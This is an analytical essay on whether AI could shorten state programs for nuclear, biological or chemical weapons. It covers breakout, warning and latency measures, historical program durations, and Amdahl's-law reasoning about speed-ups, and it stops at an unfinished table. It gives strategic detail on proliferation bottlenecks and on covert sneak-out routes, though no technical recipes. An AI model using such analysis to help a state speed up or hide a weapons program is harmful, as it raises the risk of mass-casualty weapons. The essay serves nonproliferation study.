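# AI and the Time a State Needs to Build Nuclear, Biological or Chemical Weapons

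## Time to a weapon, breakout time and warning time

Most nuclear, biological and chemical weapons have come from organized state programs, which have usually taken years. If intelligence services or international inspectors notice a program early, other governments have time to negotiate, impose sanctions or threaten force before a weapon exists. As AI systems have become useful in science and engineering, researchers and officials have begun to ask whether AI could shorten these programs and how much warning would then remain.

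Analysts time weapons programs in several ways, with different starting and stopping points, so AI can halve one of these times and leave another unchanged. Whether others would notice a faster program is a separate question. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) treats it as a contest between technologies that enable proliferation, especially in secret, and technologies that help others detect it. If the enabling technologies improve faster, a state becomes more likely to get a nuclear weapon undetected. The paper's simulations range from a case in which AI's help levels off to one in which it removes key obstacles. Their growth curves are assumptions, so the results illustrate the concern but don't measure it.

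In *Revolution or Evolution?*, a study of AI and weapons of mass destruction, Bajema and Zarka (2025) divide a weapons program into five stages. Research and development builds the knowledge, from basic science to pilot plants. In acquisition, the state obtains source materials, equipment and facilities, and in production it makes the critical material or agent in quantity. Weaponization turns the material or agent into a usable weapon through design, assembly and testing. Delivery is the means of getting the weapon to a target. Bajema and Zarka stress that a program has to master all five stages, each of which requires different skills.

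The stages can overlap, so adding up the durations of all five doesn't give the length of a program. A state can work on a weapon's design while its plants are still producing the material, and US estimates for Iran assumed this overlap, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress. Estimates also use different endpoints. The US estimates ended at a device suitable for an explosive test, whereas *Nuclear Weapons Latency*, a thesis from Texas A&M University, ends at a weapon the state could deliver. Two estimates for the same country can therefore differ by most of a stage even when they rest on the same facts.

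### Where each clock starts and stops

| Clock | Starts when | Stops when |
|---|---|---|
| Program duration | a government sets up a dedicated weapons effort | it has its first usable weapon |
| Time to a weapon | the estimate is made, from wherever the state then stands | it has one usable weapon |
| Breakout time | a state with working plants begins turning existing stocks into weapons-grade material | it has enough for one nuclear weapon |
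| Warning time | outsiders detect a move toward a weapon | the weapon is complete |

Program duration is the time a successful program took, including every false start and budget cut, so it is known only after the program succeeds. Time to a weapon is a forecast, and it can grow as well as shrink. US intelligence estimated it at three to six months for Iran before the June 2025 air strikes and nine to twelve months after them, according to anonymous sources in a wire story on which JNS's *Iran still 9-12 months from acquiring nuclear weapon* (2026) is based.

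Breakout time is much narrower and covers only the production of fissile material, meaning uranium or plutonium that can sustain a nuclear explosion. For uranium, the main work is enrichment, which raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 from under 5 percent in ordinary power-reactor fuel to about 90 percent in weapons. Breakout time includes only the last part of that work and none of the later steps in building a weapon. A list of common misperceptions from the International Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention organization, begins with the belief that breakout time measures the time to build a weapon. Greg Thielmann of the Arms Control Association, a US research and advocacy group, proposed a second measure, "effective breakout", because producing the material is only part of the path to a weapon.

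Breakout time can be much shorter than the time to a weapon. Suppose a state with running enrichment plants and a large stock of partly enriched uranium needs three weeks to make enough material for one weapon and twelve months for weaponization, and starts both on the same day. Its breakout time is three weeks, and its time to a weapon is twelve months. If AI halves the enrichment time, breakout time falls to about ten days, but the first weapon arrives on the same date as before. If AI instead halves the weaponization time, the weapon arrives six months sooner, but breakout time stays at three weeks. A government that tracked only breakout time would miss this second change and react to the first, which does not bring the weapon any closer.

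The numbers in the example are invented, but US estimates for Iran show the same kind of gap. The Congressional Research Service reports that in spring 2022 US officials put Iran's breakout time at as little as one week and estimated that its weaponization work would take about a year.

### Significant quantity

Breakout time ends when a state has enough nuclear material for one weapon. The usual measure of that amount is the "significant quantity", a unit that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to plan its inspections of civilian nuclear sites. The 2022 edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* defines it as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the agency cannot exclude the possibility of someone making a nuclear explosive device. The current values are 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (20 percent uranium-235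 or more), or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium. These figures allow for losses in processing, and the IAEA warns readers not to confuse them with critical masses, the amounts that can just sustain a chain reaction.

Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, argues that a significant quantity is neither the amount of material needed for one bomb nor the minimum for one, though it is often described in these ways. The US Department of Energy, which makes different assumptions about the adversary, uses 4 kilograms of plutonium where the IAEA uses 8. Moore estimates that if the IAEA adopted the lower figure, its inspectors would have to visit about twice as often. The choice of number has become political because the agency is chronically short of money.

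Breakout time depends on the amount of material chosen as the threshold. At a steady rate of production, a state reaches 4 kilograms in half the time it needs for 8, so two analysts could agree on everything about the state and still publish breakout times that differ by a factor of two. Anyone who wants to know whether AI has shortened a breakout time first has to check that the old and new estimates use the same threshold.

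### Sneak-out and warning time

All this assumes that the state uses plants others know about. In a sneak-out, it builds the weapon at undeclared sites. The IAEA calls a nuclear facility undeclared if the state was required to report it and did not, even if the facility is still under construction. According to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations*, US intelligence judged that Iran would be more likely to take this route than an open dash if it decided to build a weapon. The one-year breakout estimate behind the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran covered only declared plants, because nobody can calculate the output of a plant they have not found.

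In a sneak-out, the time to a weapon runs from the day the hidden work begins, but warning time runs only from the day somebody detects it. If the work takes twelve months and a foreign intelligence service finds the site after three months, nine months of warning remain, but if the service finds it after eleven, only one month remains. If nobody finds it before the weapon is finished, the warning time is zero, however slow the program was.

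The IAEA's similar-sounding planning term, detection time, is the estimated time inspectors have to notice a step toward a weapon, for example from the removal of material until the end of the path toward a weapon. Warning time begins once they have noticed. The IAEA ends that path at one significant quantity of metal suitable for a weapon, which is some way short of a finished weapon.

### Nuclear latency and three hard cases

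Nuclear latency is the condition of a state that has the skills and plants to build a nuclear weapon but has not built one. It has no fixed length and ends when the state builds a weapon or gives up the plants.

Scholars do not all use "latency" this way. Sagan (2010), in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, uses it to mean how quickly a government could develop a weapon if it chose to. Sweeney, Slanker and colleagues (2009), in *Quantifying Nuclear Weapons Latency*, also define it as an amount of time, but they give the most advanced states a "high degree of latency", so high latency means little time. Whitlark and Mehta (2019), in *Hedging Our Bets*, ask only whether a state has an operating plant for enrichment or for reprocessing (the extraction of plutonium from used reactor fuel). By their count, 32 states have met that test at some point, and ten have obtained weapons. At a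 Wilson Center workshop on latency, some participants wanted a precise, agreed definition and others thought a loose one far more useful. Using "latency" for a condition seems more convenient, if only because "time to a weapon" already names the duration.

A state that holds enough fissile material for a weapon but has no finished design has a breakout time of zero, since it has no more material to produce. Its time to a weapon is however long weaponization takes. The IAEA publishes "conversion times", which are estimates of how long it takes to turn fissile material into weapon parts. They range from days to months depending on the form of the material, and they can be badly misleading for such a state. The IAEA assumes that the necessary facilities exist, that the state has already tested the processes, and that it has built and tested all the non-nuclear parts. These cautious assumptions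 make sense for deciding how often to inspect, which is what the IAEA uses the figures for, but the figures don't predict how long a state without a design would take.

In the opposite case, a state has a workable design but no fissile material. Its breakout time is undefined, because the term presupposes an existing enrichment plant, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Do Countries Create Nuclear Weapons?* explains. The time to a weapon must include building the plant. People most often get this case wrong, and Sagan traces how one such error developed. In 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, cited estimates that 40 or more countries had the know-how to produce nuclear weapons, and added that the margin of security was thin if they also had the fissile material. An Austrian government statement changed "know-how" to "technical capability". Greenpeace went further and claimed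 that 35 to 40 countries could build a weapon in several months.

Scholars made a similar mistake with more elaborate methods. One widely used data set counted 48 states with a latent weapons capability in 1992, based on indicators such as steel output and car manufacturing and on the assumption that any state could buy uranium on the open market. A later one ranked Trinidad and Tobago above North Korea for 2001, five years before North Korea's first nuclear test. Sagan argues that both measured what was easy to count and left out enriched uranium and plutonium.

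People could make the same mistake about AI. A system that spread design knowledge widely would add states, perhaps many, to any list of those with the know-how, but a state with no enrichment or reprocessing plant would still have to wait for fissile material.

Japan has advanced civilian nuclear plants and a large stock of plutonium but no weapons program. At the end of 2025 it owned about 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium (plutonium extracted from used fuel), with 9.9 tonnes in Japan and the rest in Britain and France, according to the Cabinet Office's *Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026). At 8 kilograms per significant quantity, the plutonium in Japan alone amounts to roughly 1,240 significant quantities. Japanese law restricts nuclear activity to peaceful purposes. All of Japan's nuclear material is under IAEA inspection, and in June 2026 the agency concluded that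 all of it had remained in peaceful use.

Most of these measures of time do not fit Japan. It has no weapons program, so there is no program duration. There is little breakout time to measure because the plutonium is already separated, though it is in civilian fuel and powders that a weapons effort would first have to convert. Time to a weapon would start from a decision that no Japanese government has taken, and warning time would start from some sign of that decision. In 2025 the stock inside Japan rose by almost 1.3 tonnes, or about 160 significant quantities, because reactor fuel made from Japanese plutonium arrived from France for the Takahama power station. Using the stock to judge how close Japan is to a weapon would make that delivery look like an emergency.

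The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026) reports that the operator expects Japan's reprocessing plant at Rokkasho to extract its first 0.6 tonnes of plutonium in the second half of fiscal 2027 and reach a capacity of 3.2 tonnes a year in fiscal 2030. AI could make Japanese engineers faster at all of this without starting a weapons clock, because latency is only the ability to build a weapon, and the clock cannot start unless the government wants one.

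### Uplift

Uplift is what an actor can do with an AI system beyond what it could do without one. Bajema and Zarka note that writers on biological weapons tend to reserve the word for novices who gain skills they lacked, and speak of "raising the ceiling" when AI improves people who are already skilled. The second idea better fits most states with a serious program. Such a state might well have built the weapon anyway, and AI may only save it time.

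Measuring how AI changes the time to a weapon requires comparing a state that uses AI with the same state without it. A comparison with a state that built its bomb in the 1960s would also include the effects of sixty years of better computers, machine tools and published science, and a comparison with a poorer neighbor would include the effects of the neighbor's poverty. A state can also do much of the work without AI, because it has engineers and money and because, as Bajema and Zarka point out, many of the technical problems were solved decades ago with conventional methods.

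Nobody can observe how long a weapons program that used AI would have taken without it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that measuring uplift takes an explicit comparison, such as similar users with and without AI, and that the result depends on the task, the users, the model and the baseline. Researchers can make this comparison with volunteers doing a laboratory task. A government runs its program only once, with or without AI, so analysts have to estimate how long the other version would have taken, and any error in that estimate becomes an error in the uplift. If a program takes eight years with AI and would have taken ten without it, the uplift is two years. If it would have taken nine, the uplift is one year, and if it would have taken eight, AI saved no time.

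### Biological and chemical programs

There is no agreed measure of breakout time for biological or chemical weapons. Such a measure requires a scarce material that every program must have, a standard for how much of it is enough, and plants whose output outsiders can estimate. Nuclear weapons meet all three conditions. Biological weapons need no fissile material, and Bajema and Zarka describe their development as far more enmeshed with commercial industry, with much of the technology used in medicine and agriculture also potentially usable for a weapon. A country with a modern biotechnology sector therefore has many of the tools for ordinary reasons, so there is no date from which to start counting breakout time.

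It is also unclear when to stop the clock for a biological weapon. There is no agreed significant quantity for living agents, which grow. The end point also depends on the weapon's purpose. Bajema and Zarka describe a shift from Cold War battlefield use toward covert, targeted or deniable operations, and "one usable weapon" means something very different for an army than for an assassin. Chemical weapons pose much the same problem, since a program draws on precursor chemicals and industrial equipment from a large civilian industry.

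Program duration, time to a weapon and warning time are still meaningful for biological programs, but they are harder to estimate because few state programs are documented and governments have almost always kept them secret. Outsiders usually have more trouble determining what a government intends to use its laboratories for, and they cannot settle that by measuring stocks or plant capacity.

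## How long past weapons programs took

The few weapons programs that ran without AI are the closest thing to a baseline for any claim that AI has sped one up. In *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, Bleek (2017) counts some 31 countries that have at least explored a nuclear weapons program since the late 1930s. Of these, 17 launched a program and ten acquired weapons they could deliver.

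### Seventeen nuclear programs

In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, the political scientist Jacques Hymans compared how long 17 nuclear programs lasted. He took most of his dates from a data set by Sonali Singh and Christopher Way, which separates states that explored nuclear weapons from states that pursued them. He included only states whose leaders had decided to build a bomb. This excludes Nazi Germany, Switzerland, Sweden and Taiwan, which most scholars think only explored the option.

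Hymans measures each program from the leadership's decision to the first successful nuclear test, or to the date when untested weapons entered service. For a failed program, he measures to the date when the state gave up. The end years below are his start years plus his durations.

| State | Start | First weapon or end | Years | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | weapon |
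| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | weapon |
| Britain | 1946 | 1952 | 6 | weapon |
| France | 1954 | 1960 | 6 | weapon |
| China | 1955 | 1964 | 9 | weapon |
| Israel | 1958 | 1973 | 15 | weapon |
| India | 1964 | 1974 | 10 | test of a "peaceful" device |
| Libya | 1970 | 2003 | 33 | gave up |
| South Korea | 1970 | 1978 | 8 | gave up |
| Pakistan | 1972 | 1990 | 18 | weapon |
| South Africa | 1974 | 1979 | 5 | weapon |
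| Yugoslavia | 1974 | 1987 | 13 | gave up |
| Brazil | 1978 | 1990 | 12 | gave up |
| North Korea | 1980 | 2009 | 29 | weapon |
| Iraq | 1982 | 1991 | 9 | gave up |
| Iran | 1985 | none by 2011 | 26 so far | uncertain |
| Syria | 2001 | 2007 | 6 | gave up |

All seven nuclear weapons programs that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began in 1970 or later, only three succeeded, in about 17 years on average. Iran's was the only one still undecided when Hymans wrote, and Iran still had no nuclear weapon in 2026.

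Most analysts had expected the opposite. In 1976 the economist and nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling predicted that within ten or fifteen years even comparatively non-industrial countries would have little difficulty producing nuclear bombs if their governments backed the effort. In 2009 Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman, two veterans of the US nuclear establishment, wrote that any well-industrialized society with the talent, money and determination could build a nuclear weapon in less than three years, which no state in the table has done.

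The 17-year average covers only three programs, though, and North Korea accounts for more than half of the total years. Without North Korea, the average falls to 11.5 years. South Africa took five years, faster than five of the seven states that started before 1970. The table better supports a narrower claim, that fast programs became rare. Of the programs that began after South Africa's, only North Korea's had produced a weapon by 2011, and it took 29 years.

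### Failed programs have no duration

Hymans's averages cover only the programs that succeeded, because a program that never produced a weapon has no time to a first weapon. Libya's program ran for 33 years without producing one, so we know only that 33 years were not enough. Statisticians call an observation like this "censored". The same problem arises when a medical trial ends while some patients are still alive. Averaging the survival times of only those who died would make the disease look deadlier than it is.

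A simple way to account for failed programs is to divide the total years that states spent trying by the number of successes. The seven early programs spent 53 years in total, or about 7.6 years per success. The ten later programs had spent 159 years by 2011 and had three successes, or 53 years per success. Years per success rose about sevenfold, while the average time for successful programs alone a little more than doubled.

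This correction unrealistically assumes that a program is as likely to succeed in its thirtieth year as in its third, and that states give up for reasons unrelated to their prospects. Governments that see little progress are presumably more likely to quit, in which case the failed programs would have needed even longer than the correction implies. On the other hand, Libya and Yugoslavia account for 46 of the 159 years, and both seem to have achieved little in that time. Without them, the figure falls to 38 years per success. These numbers are too rough to predict how long a new program would take, but they suggest that 17 years is too short a baseline for a typical program since 1970.

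Recent programs add another bias. Syria's began in 2001, so it could have counted as a success in 2011 only if it had finished within ten years. Slow programs that started late are recorded as unfinished or left out, so the average time for recent successes is skewed toward the quick ones.

Failed programs also make AI's effect harder to estimate. An analyst can ask how many years AI saved a state that would have succeeded anyway, but if the state would otherwise have failed, there is no finished program to compare with. Counting only the years saved would then miss the larger effect, which is that AI helped the state succeed at all.

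The table omits undiscovered programs. Syria's does not appear in Singh and Way's 2004 data because outsiders learned of it only in 2007. The IAEA and Western intelligence services missed the scale of Iraq's program until after the 1991 Gulf War. Programs that a state quietly abandoned after a few years are probably the easiest to miss, so the true failure rate may be higher than the table shows.

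### Why the datasets disagree

Researchers often publish different durations for the same country's weapons program. Montgomery and Sagan (2009), in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, list this as the first of five serious problems in the field. Programs' start and end dates are ambiguous and hard to code, and researchers rarely check whether their findings hold up if they choose different dates.

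Much of the difficulty in measuring how long a weapons program took is deciding when it began. One common rule uses the year in which a country's highest decision maker authorized the program, but secret decisions leave few records, and many programs began in steps. R Documentation's *nuclearWeaponStates*, the notes to a data set for the statistical software R, gives two possible start dates for the United States: Albert Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt, dated August 1939, and the official authorization in January 1942. The data set uses the later date, which puts the first test, in July 1945, three and a half years after the start. Counting from the letter would make it almost six. The same notes date the start of the Soviet program to the bombing of Hiroshima, although Russian scientists had been studying uranium since before the First World War.

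Estimates can differ more for other states. A review of Hymans's book from the Carnegie Endowment (2013), a US think tank, says that China tested its first device after "about half a decade", while the book gives nine years. The reviewer presumably counted from a later point in the project. Hymans's estimates for North Korea also vary. His table has the program starting in 1980, but in The Diplomat (2012) he wrote that the country had been trying for at least 30 years and "probably more like 50". Using the longer figure would raise North Korea's time from 29 years to about 47, and the average for successful programs since 1970 from 17 years to 23.

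Rounding makes program lengths less precise even when the dates are firm. The table counts the French program from Prime Minister Pierre Mendès France's decision on December 26, 1954, to the country's first test on February 13, 1960. That is a little over five years, but the table lists six because it subtracts calendar years. For a program this short, the rounding adds nearly a fifth to the length.

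The end date of a weapons program depends on what counts as having the bomb. Our World in Data's *Country position on nuclear weapons* (2024), which draws on Bleek's chronology, counts a state as a nuclear power once it has a nuclear device it can deliver, so a test is neither necessary nor sufficient. Hymans generally ends the timeline at the first successful test. The difference matters most for India, whose 1974 explosion ended a project to build a "peaceful nuclear explosive" and did not by itself give India a weapon it could deliver. India's ten years therefore understate how long it took to get a usable weapon. Hymans also treats North Korea's 2006 test as a failure and counts the 2009 test instead, which adds three years to North Korea's timeline.

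Researchers also disagree about which states had a program at all. Singh and Way list Argentina as pursuing nuclear weapons from 1978 to 1990. Hymans, who studied the case in detail, concluded that Argentina never had a weapons project and removed it from the list. He also moved Yugoslavia from "explored" to "pursued" because its leader Josip Broz Tito ordered the development of a bomb in 1974. He suspects that Singh and Way put Yugoslavia in the lower category because nothing came of its effort, which would be the wrong reason in a study of how programs fail. Two published summaries of Bleek's paper give different counts of the states that launched programs, one 17 and the other 16.

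*Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) avoids having to judge governments' intentions by listing plants instead. It covers 241 enrichment and reprocessing plants that 31 countries built between 1939 and 2012. Bleek's count of countries that explored weapons is also 31, but the two lists measure different things. The Netherlands, for example, has enrichment plants but has shown no serious interest in a bomb. Plant records can help date the beginning of nuclear latency, but they cannot show when a government decided to build a weapon. The list may also be incomplete, as Fuhrmann and Tkach accept, because 21 of the 31 countries built at least one plant in secret.

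Hymans reports that other lists of dedicated programs show the same basic trends, even though they code the programs differently. Changing one country's figure by two or three years would not hide a slowdown of this size, but such disagreements matter more when the effect is smaller. If AI shortened a program by a year, the change would be smaller than the gap between two reasonable start dates for the Manhattan Project.

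### Hymans's explanation: management

Hymans blames the slowdown mainly on management. In his account, a weapons program needs many scientists and engineers to work carefully for years, and they do so only if political leaders let them make technical decisions on technical grounds. In *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, he uses a distinction from the sociologist Max Weber to explain why some leaders allow this. States with "legal-rational" institutions have strong barriers against political interference in the work of officials and scientists. In "neopatrimonial" states, power centers on a ruler who can interfere at will, and the bureaucracy expects him to. The more such a ruler wants the bomb, the more he is likely to meddle. Most of the early programs were in legal-rational states, and most of the later ones were in neopatrimonial states.

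He also rejects lack of nuclear experience and lack of money as explanations. Almost every state that started a program after 1970 had already run a research reactor for years, while the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain finished quickly even though the field was new. The states that failed had, on average, a considerably higher income per person when they started than the states that succeeded, and Iraq spent about a billion dollars without getting a bomb.

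The 1970 Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, could help explain why weapons programs slowed, since the timing fits. Hymans gives it some credit but argues that its inspections were weak until the early 1990s, by which time programs had already slowed. This argument seems incomplete, because even weak inspections might push a state to hide its work, which takes time.

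China is hard for Hymans's theory to explain, because Mao Zedong's government was a clear example of personal rule, yet its program succeeded in nine years. Hymans credits the project's leader, General Nie Rongzhen, who put scientific skill ahead of political reliability. China finished three years ahead of its target. In 1966, two years after the test, Mao launched the Cultural Revolution, which sent many leading scientists to work on farms and stalled China's nuclear submarine project. Hymans argues that a merely competent manager would not have finished before the Cultural Revolution, and that China might have waited another decade for the bomb.

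Iraqi scientists were enthusiastic at first, after Israel bombed Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor in 1981. According to Hymans, Saddam Hussein's government then wore down their morale with years of distrust and bullying. By 1991 the program had made only tiny amounts of enriched uranium, none of it highly enriched. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq also tried to build a single bomb within months, using highly enriched uranium that France and Russia had supplied for other purposes, but it made almost no progress.

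In principle, Libya had the simplest task, because it bought a complete kit for a centrifuge enrichment plant and blueprints for a nuclear device from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. But when IAEA inspectors came to remove the equipment, much of it was still in its packing crates.

Young scientists from Tito's Yugoslavia went to North America and Western Europe for advanced training. Thousands of Yugoslav scientists and engineers eventually left for good, including several key members of the original nuclear team. Some of those who stayed worked against the weapons effort.

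These cases are good evidence that management matters, but weaker evidence for the wider theory that state institutions determine how efficient a program will be. Someone who already knows whether a program succeeded can easily find good or bad management to explain the result, and a theory that attributes China's success to an exceptional general can be made to fit almost any outcome. A better test would rate the management of several programs before anyone knew how they ended, but 17 programs, most of them partly secret, are too few to do this properly.

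### Kemp's centrifuges

The gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning machine that enriches uranium, has become the usual choice for states that want a weapon. R. Scott Kemp's *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) reviews the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and concludes that nearly all states could build a basic centrifuge without foreign help. Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, said in an interview for MIT News' *3 Questions* that the technology became easier to develop in the 1970s and 1980s, the same years in which Hymans finds programs slowing down.

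The two findings are compatible because Kemp studied the development of one technology, the centrifuge, while Hymans timed whole programs, from a leader's decision to build a bomb to its completion. More than a dozen countries developed centrifuges independently, including Italy and Sweden, which never built a nuclear weapon. A state can develop centrifuges without its leader ever deciding to build a bomb.

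Kemp's cases also point to a selection effect in the table. By the 1970s, many of the states with the best engineers and institutions had decided against building a bomb, often because they valued their ties with the United States and other allies. The states that still tried were disproportionately poor, isolated or badly governed. The 17-year average comes from states that tried after 1970, so it is a much weaker guide to how long Sweden or Japan would need.

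Kemp and Hymans disagree about how common bad management is. Kemp agrees that the remaining difficulty is knowing how to run a research and development program, but he names only Libya and possibly Iraq as states whose own institutions held them back. He expects this to remain a barrier for a small subset of future programs. Hymans considers bad management the usual condition of recent programs. Their disagreement matters for the baseline, because if Kemp is right, a competent state that decided to build a bomb today could be much faster than the recent average.

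Old forecasts suggest caution about such estimates. An early official US estimate, found in 1960 documents published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, was that non-industrial countries such as Cuba or Egypt would need about eight years by the centrifuge route, and only with help from a more advanced country. Pakistan, which used centrifuges and had outside help, took 18 years according to Hymans's table. Libya bought the equipment but never got it working.

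### Biological and chemical programs

There is no table like Hymans's for biological weapons, because it can be hard to establish when a program produced its first usable weapon. Program duration is the time to that point, not the program's whole lifetime. The United States ran an offensive program from the Second World War until President Richard Nixon ended it in 1969, and it had a usable weapon in the early 1950s, after less than a decade. The Soviet program began in the late 1920s and expanded greatly in the 1970s, after Moscow had signed the treaty that bans biological weapons. President Boris Yeltsin ordered its end in 1992. Outsiders cannot date the first usable Soviet weapon with any confidence.

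Iraq's biological weapons program is the clearest case, because UN inspectors investigated it in detail after the 1991 war. Iraq restarted the work in 1985 and had filled bombs and missile warheads by the end of 1990, about five years later. Counting from its earlier attempt in the mid-1970s gives about 16 years. Start dates are at least as much of a problem for biological programs as for nuclear ones.

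Chemical programs appear to have been faster. After some work in the 1970s, Iraq set up its main chemical weapons project in 1981 and was using the weapons against Iranian troops by 1983. Syria began in the 1970s with outside help, was making its own weapons in the 1980s, and agreed to give them up in 2013. Libya produced a chemical agent in the 1980s and renounced its chemical and nuclear programs together in 2003.

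Iraq and Libya each pursued more than one type of weapon under a single ruler and with much the same institutions. In the 1980s, Saddam Hussein's government obtained chemical weapons within a few years and biological weapons within about five, but had no nuclear weapon after nine. Libya made a chemical agent but failed to build a nuclear bomb. Management alone therefore cannot explain why some programs succeeded and others failed, though it probably matters more when the task is harder. The comparison is imperfect because Iraq's war with Iran made chemical weapons much more urgent than the others.

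Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of biological weapons at George Mason University, examines in her 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons* why programs with ample money and equipment so often fell short of their goals. Drawing on archives and interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists, she argues that the greatest barrier to making biological weapons is a lack of tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain through practice and that written instructions do not convey. Living organisms are sensitive to handling and often behave unpredictably, so a scientist who has every relevant document may still be unable to repeat a colleague's result.

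Tacit knowledge passes mostly between people who work together, so a weapons program needs stable teams and scientists who can discuss their failures with colleagues at other sites. Covert programs tend to split the work among separate groups and limit what each group knows about the others. This helps them avoid discovery but can also slow them down. The Soviet program employed tens of thousands of people, but its secrecy hindered the exchange of knowledge that could have made better use of them.

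Ben Ouagrham-Gormley agrees with Hymans that organization is important, and her evidence has similar limits. She has only a handful of programs to study, and former scientists may blame secrecy or bad managers for delays that had other causes. Iraq's five years also show that a government that accepts a crude weapon may not need to wait for the expertise a reliable one requires. Her account is better at explaining why programs disappointed their sponsors than how long it takes to get a weapon that a desperate government might use.

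### Which delays came from a lack of knowledge

Nuclear weapons programs did not become faster between the 1940s and the 2000s, even though published knowledge about the weapons grew enormously and more countries had trained nuclear scientists. If a lack of knowledge had been the main cause of delay, programs should have sped up. This is the best historical reason to doubt that better access to information shortens programs by much. The evidence is inconclusive, because different kinds of states were seeking the weapons in the later decades and other governments were working harder to stop them.

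Analysts generally treat getting fissile material as the hardest step in a nuclear program, and lack of it is the most commonly cited cause of delay. A state has to learn how to make the plants that produce it work, and building and running them also takes time. India was the only state in Hymans's table with ready access to separated fissile material when it started, but it still took ten years to test a device, so material was not its only problem. Chemical and biological programs have no equivalent of fissile material, which may be one reason Iraq's were faster.

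Skill is also a form of knowledge, although much of it is tacit. Libya had blueprints and equipment but lacked people who could use them. Its failure shows that documents were not enough, but it does not show whether an outside adviser, human or AI, could replace years of practice.

Advice is also of little use to a government that cannot judge it. After the Second World War, Argentina's president, Juan Perón, backed Ronald Richter, an Austrian physicist with no peer-reviewed publications who promised him controlled nuclear fusion. Four years later Richter announced a breakthrough, but he had misread his own experiment, and by then Perón had lost the support of Argentina's physicists. The country had the knowledge it needed, but Perón relied on Richter instead.

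Bad organization is mostly not a technical problem, though good advice may fix part of it because managers can learn to plan a project better. The failures that Hymans describes in Iraq came from a ruler who distrusted his scientists, and technical information would not have changed that. Governments also deliberately compartmentalize covert programs because they fear discovery.

Political delays have even less to do with science. Several later French prime ministers tried to ignore Mendès France's 1954 decision, but France still tested a device in 1960. Leaders also change their minds, run out of money or decide that a bomb would lose them an ally. Faster research would help a wavering government only if the result arrived before it lost interest.

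Outside interference depends on what other governments know and how they respond. Israel destroyed a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007, and the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended Iraq's main effort. More technical knowledge cannot undo the damage from a strike, but it may help a state rebuild or choose a site that is harder to find. Interference can also backfire. Hymans argues that Israel's 1981 strike gave Iraq's scientists a reason to work on a weapon, and that an attack on Iran could do the same for scientists who had been reluctant.

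## From a faster task to a shorter program

AI can make one task in a weapons program many times faster and still shorten the program very little, because the rest of the work takes as long as before. One measure of the effect on the whole program is the share of time saved, which is the time AI removes divided by the program's duration without AI. If AI shortens a ten-year program by two years, the share is 20 percent.

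### The share-of-time formula

Suppose that one part of a program takes up a share p of its duration, and that AI makes this part s times faster. Count the original duration as 1. The work that AI does not affect took 1 − p and still does. The work that AI speeds up used to take p and now takes p/s. Adding the two gives the new duration as a fraction of the old one:

new duration = (1 − p) + p/s

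Subtracting this from 1 gives the share of time saved:

share of time saved = p × (1 − 1/s)

The saving stays below p however large s becomes, because 1/s is always above zero. It would equal p only if AI did the work instantly. Speeding up a task that takes a tenth of a program's time can therefore never save more than a tenth of that time.

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. In *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, Amdahl (1967) made the argument about computers with many processors. Extra processors cannot shorten the steps of a calculation that have to run one after another, so those steps limit how fast the whole calculation can get.

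Most of the possible saving comes from modest speed-ups. Doubling the speed of a task saves half of p, a fourfold speed-up saves three quarters, and a tenfold speed-up saves 90 percent. Going from a tenfold to a thousandfold speed-up adds less than a tenth of p.

The share p is a share of calendar time, not of effort. A stage may employ most of a program's engineers but take up only a small part of its schedule. AI that replaced most of those engineers would then save a lot of money but very little time.

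### A ten-year example

A hypothetical ten-year program has three consecutive stages: three years of design, five of producing the material, and two of assembly. If AI makes design four times faster, design takes nine months and the program takes 0.75 + 5 + 2 = 7.75 years, a saving of 2.25 years, or 22.5 percent. The formula gives the same result with p = 0.3 and s = 4. Even if AI made design instant, the program would still take seven years, a saving of 30 percent.

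If AI makes design four times faster, applying that speedup to the whole program gives an estimate of two and a half years to a weapon, which is more than five years too short.

Checking the AI's work can also reduce the saving. If engineers need an extra year to verify the faster design, the program takes 8.75 years and the saving shrinks to 12.5 percent. The formula still holds if the year of checking counts as part of design. Design then takes 1.75 years instead of three, so s is about 1.7 rather than 4.

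### The critical path

The three stages can overlap, and US estimates for Iran assumed that some of the work would. Suppose the state in the example starts design and material production on the same day, and assembly needs both. The design is ready after three years, but assembly cannot begin until the material is ready after five, so the program takes seven years. If AI makes design four times faster, the finished design sits unused for more than four years instead of two, and the program still takes seven.

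The critical path is the chain of dependent stages that sets the length of a project. Here it consists of material production and then assembly. Design is not on this path, so speeding it up does not shorten the project. GAO's *Ten Best Practices*, a scheduling guide from the office that audits US federal spending, defines "total float" as the time an activity can slip before it delays the program's estimated finish date. Design has two years of float in this example, and finishing it sooner only adds to that.

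The formula therefore works only if p measures time on the critical path. Design involves three years of work, but removing all of it would not make the first weapon ready any sooner, so p for design is zero.

A speed-up can also move the critical path. Suppose AI makes material production two and a half times faster, cutting it from five years to two. Design still takes three years, so assembly now has to wait for the design, and the program takes 3 + 2 = 5 years. The formula gives four years because it leaves out design, which runs alongside material production. The program is only two years shorter, although material production is three years shorter.

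Once the path has moved, faster design does save time. If AI speeds up both stages, the program takes four years, one year less than with faster material production alone. The table shows how long the invented program takes in each case.

| What AI speeds up | Stages in sequence | Design alongside material production |
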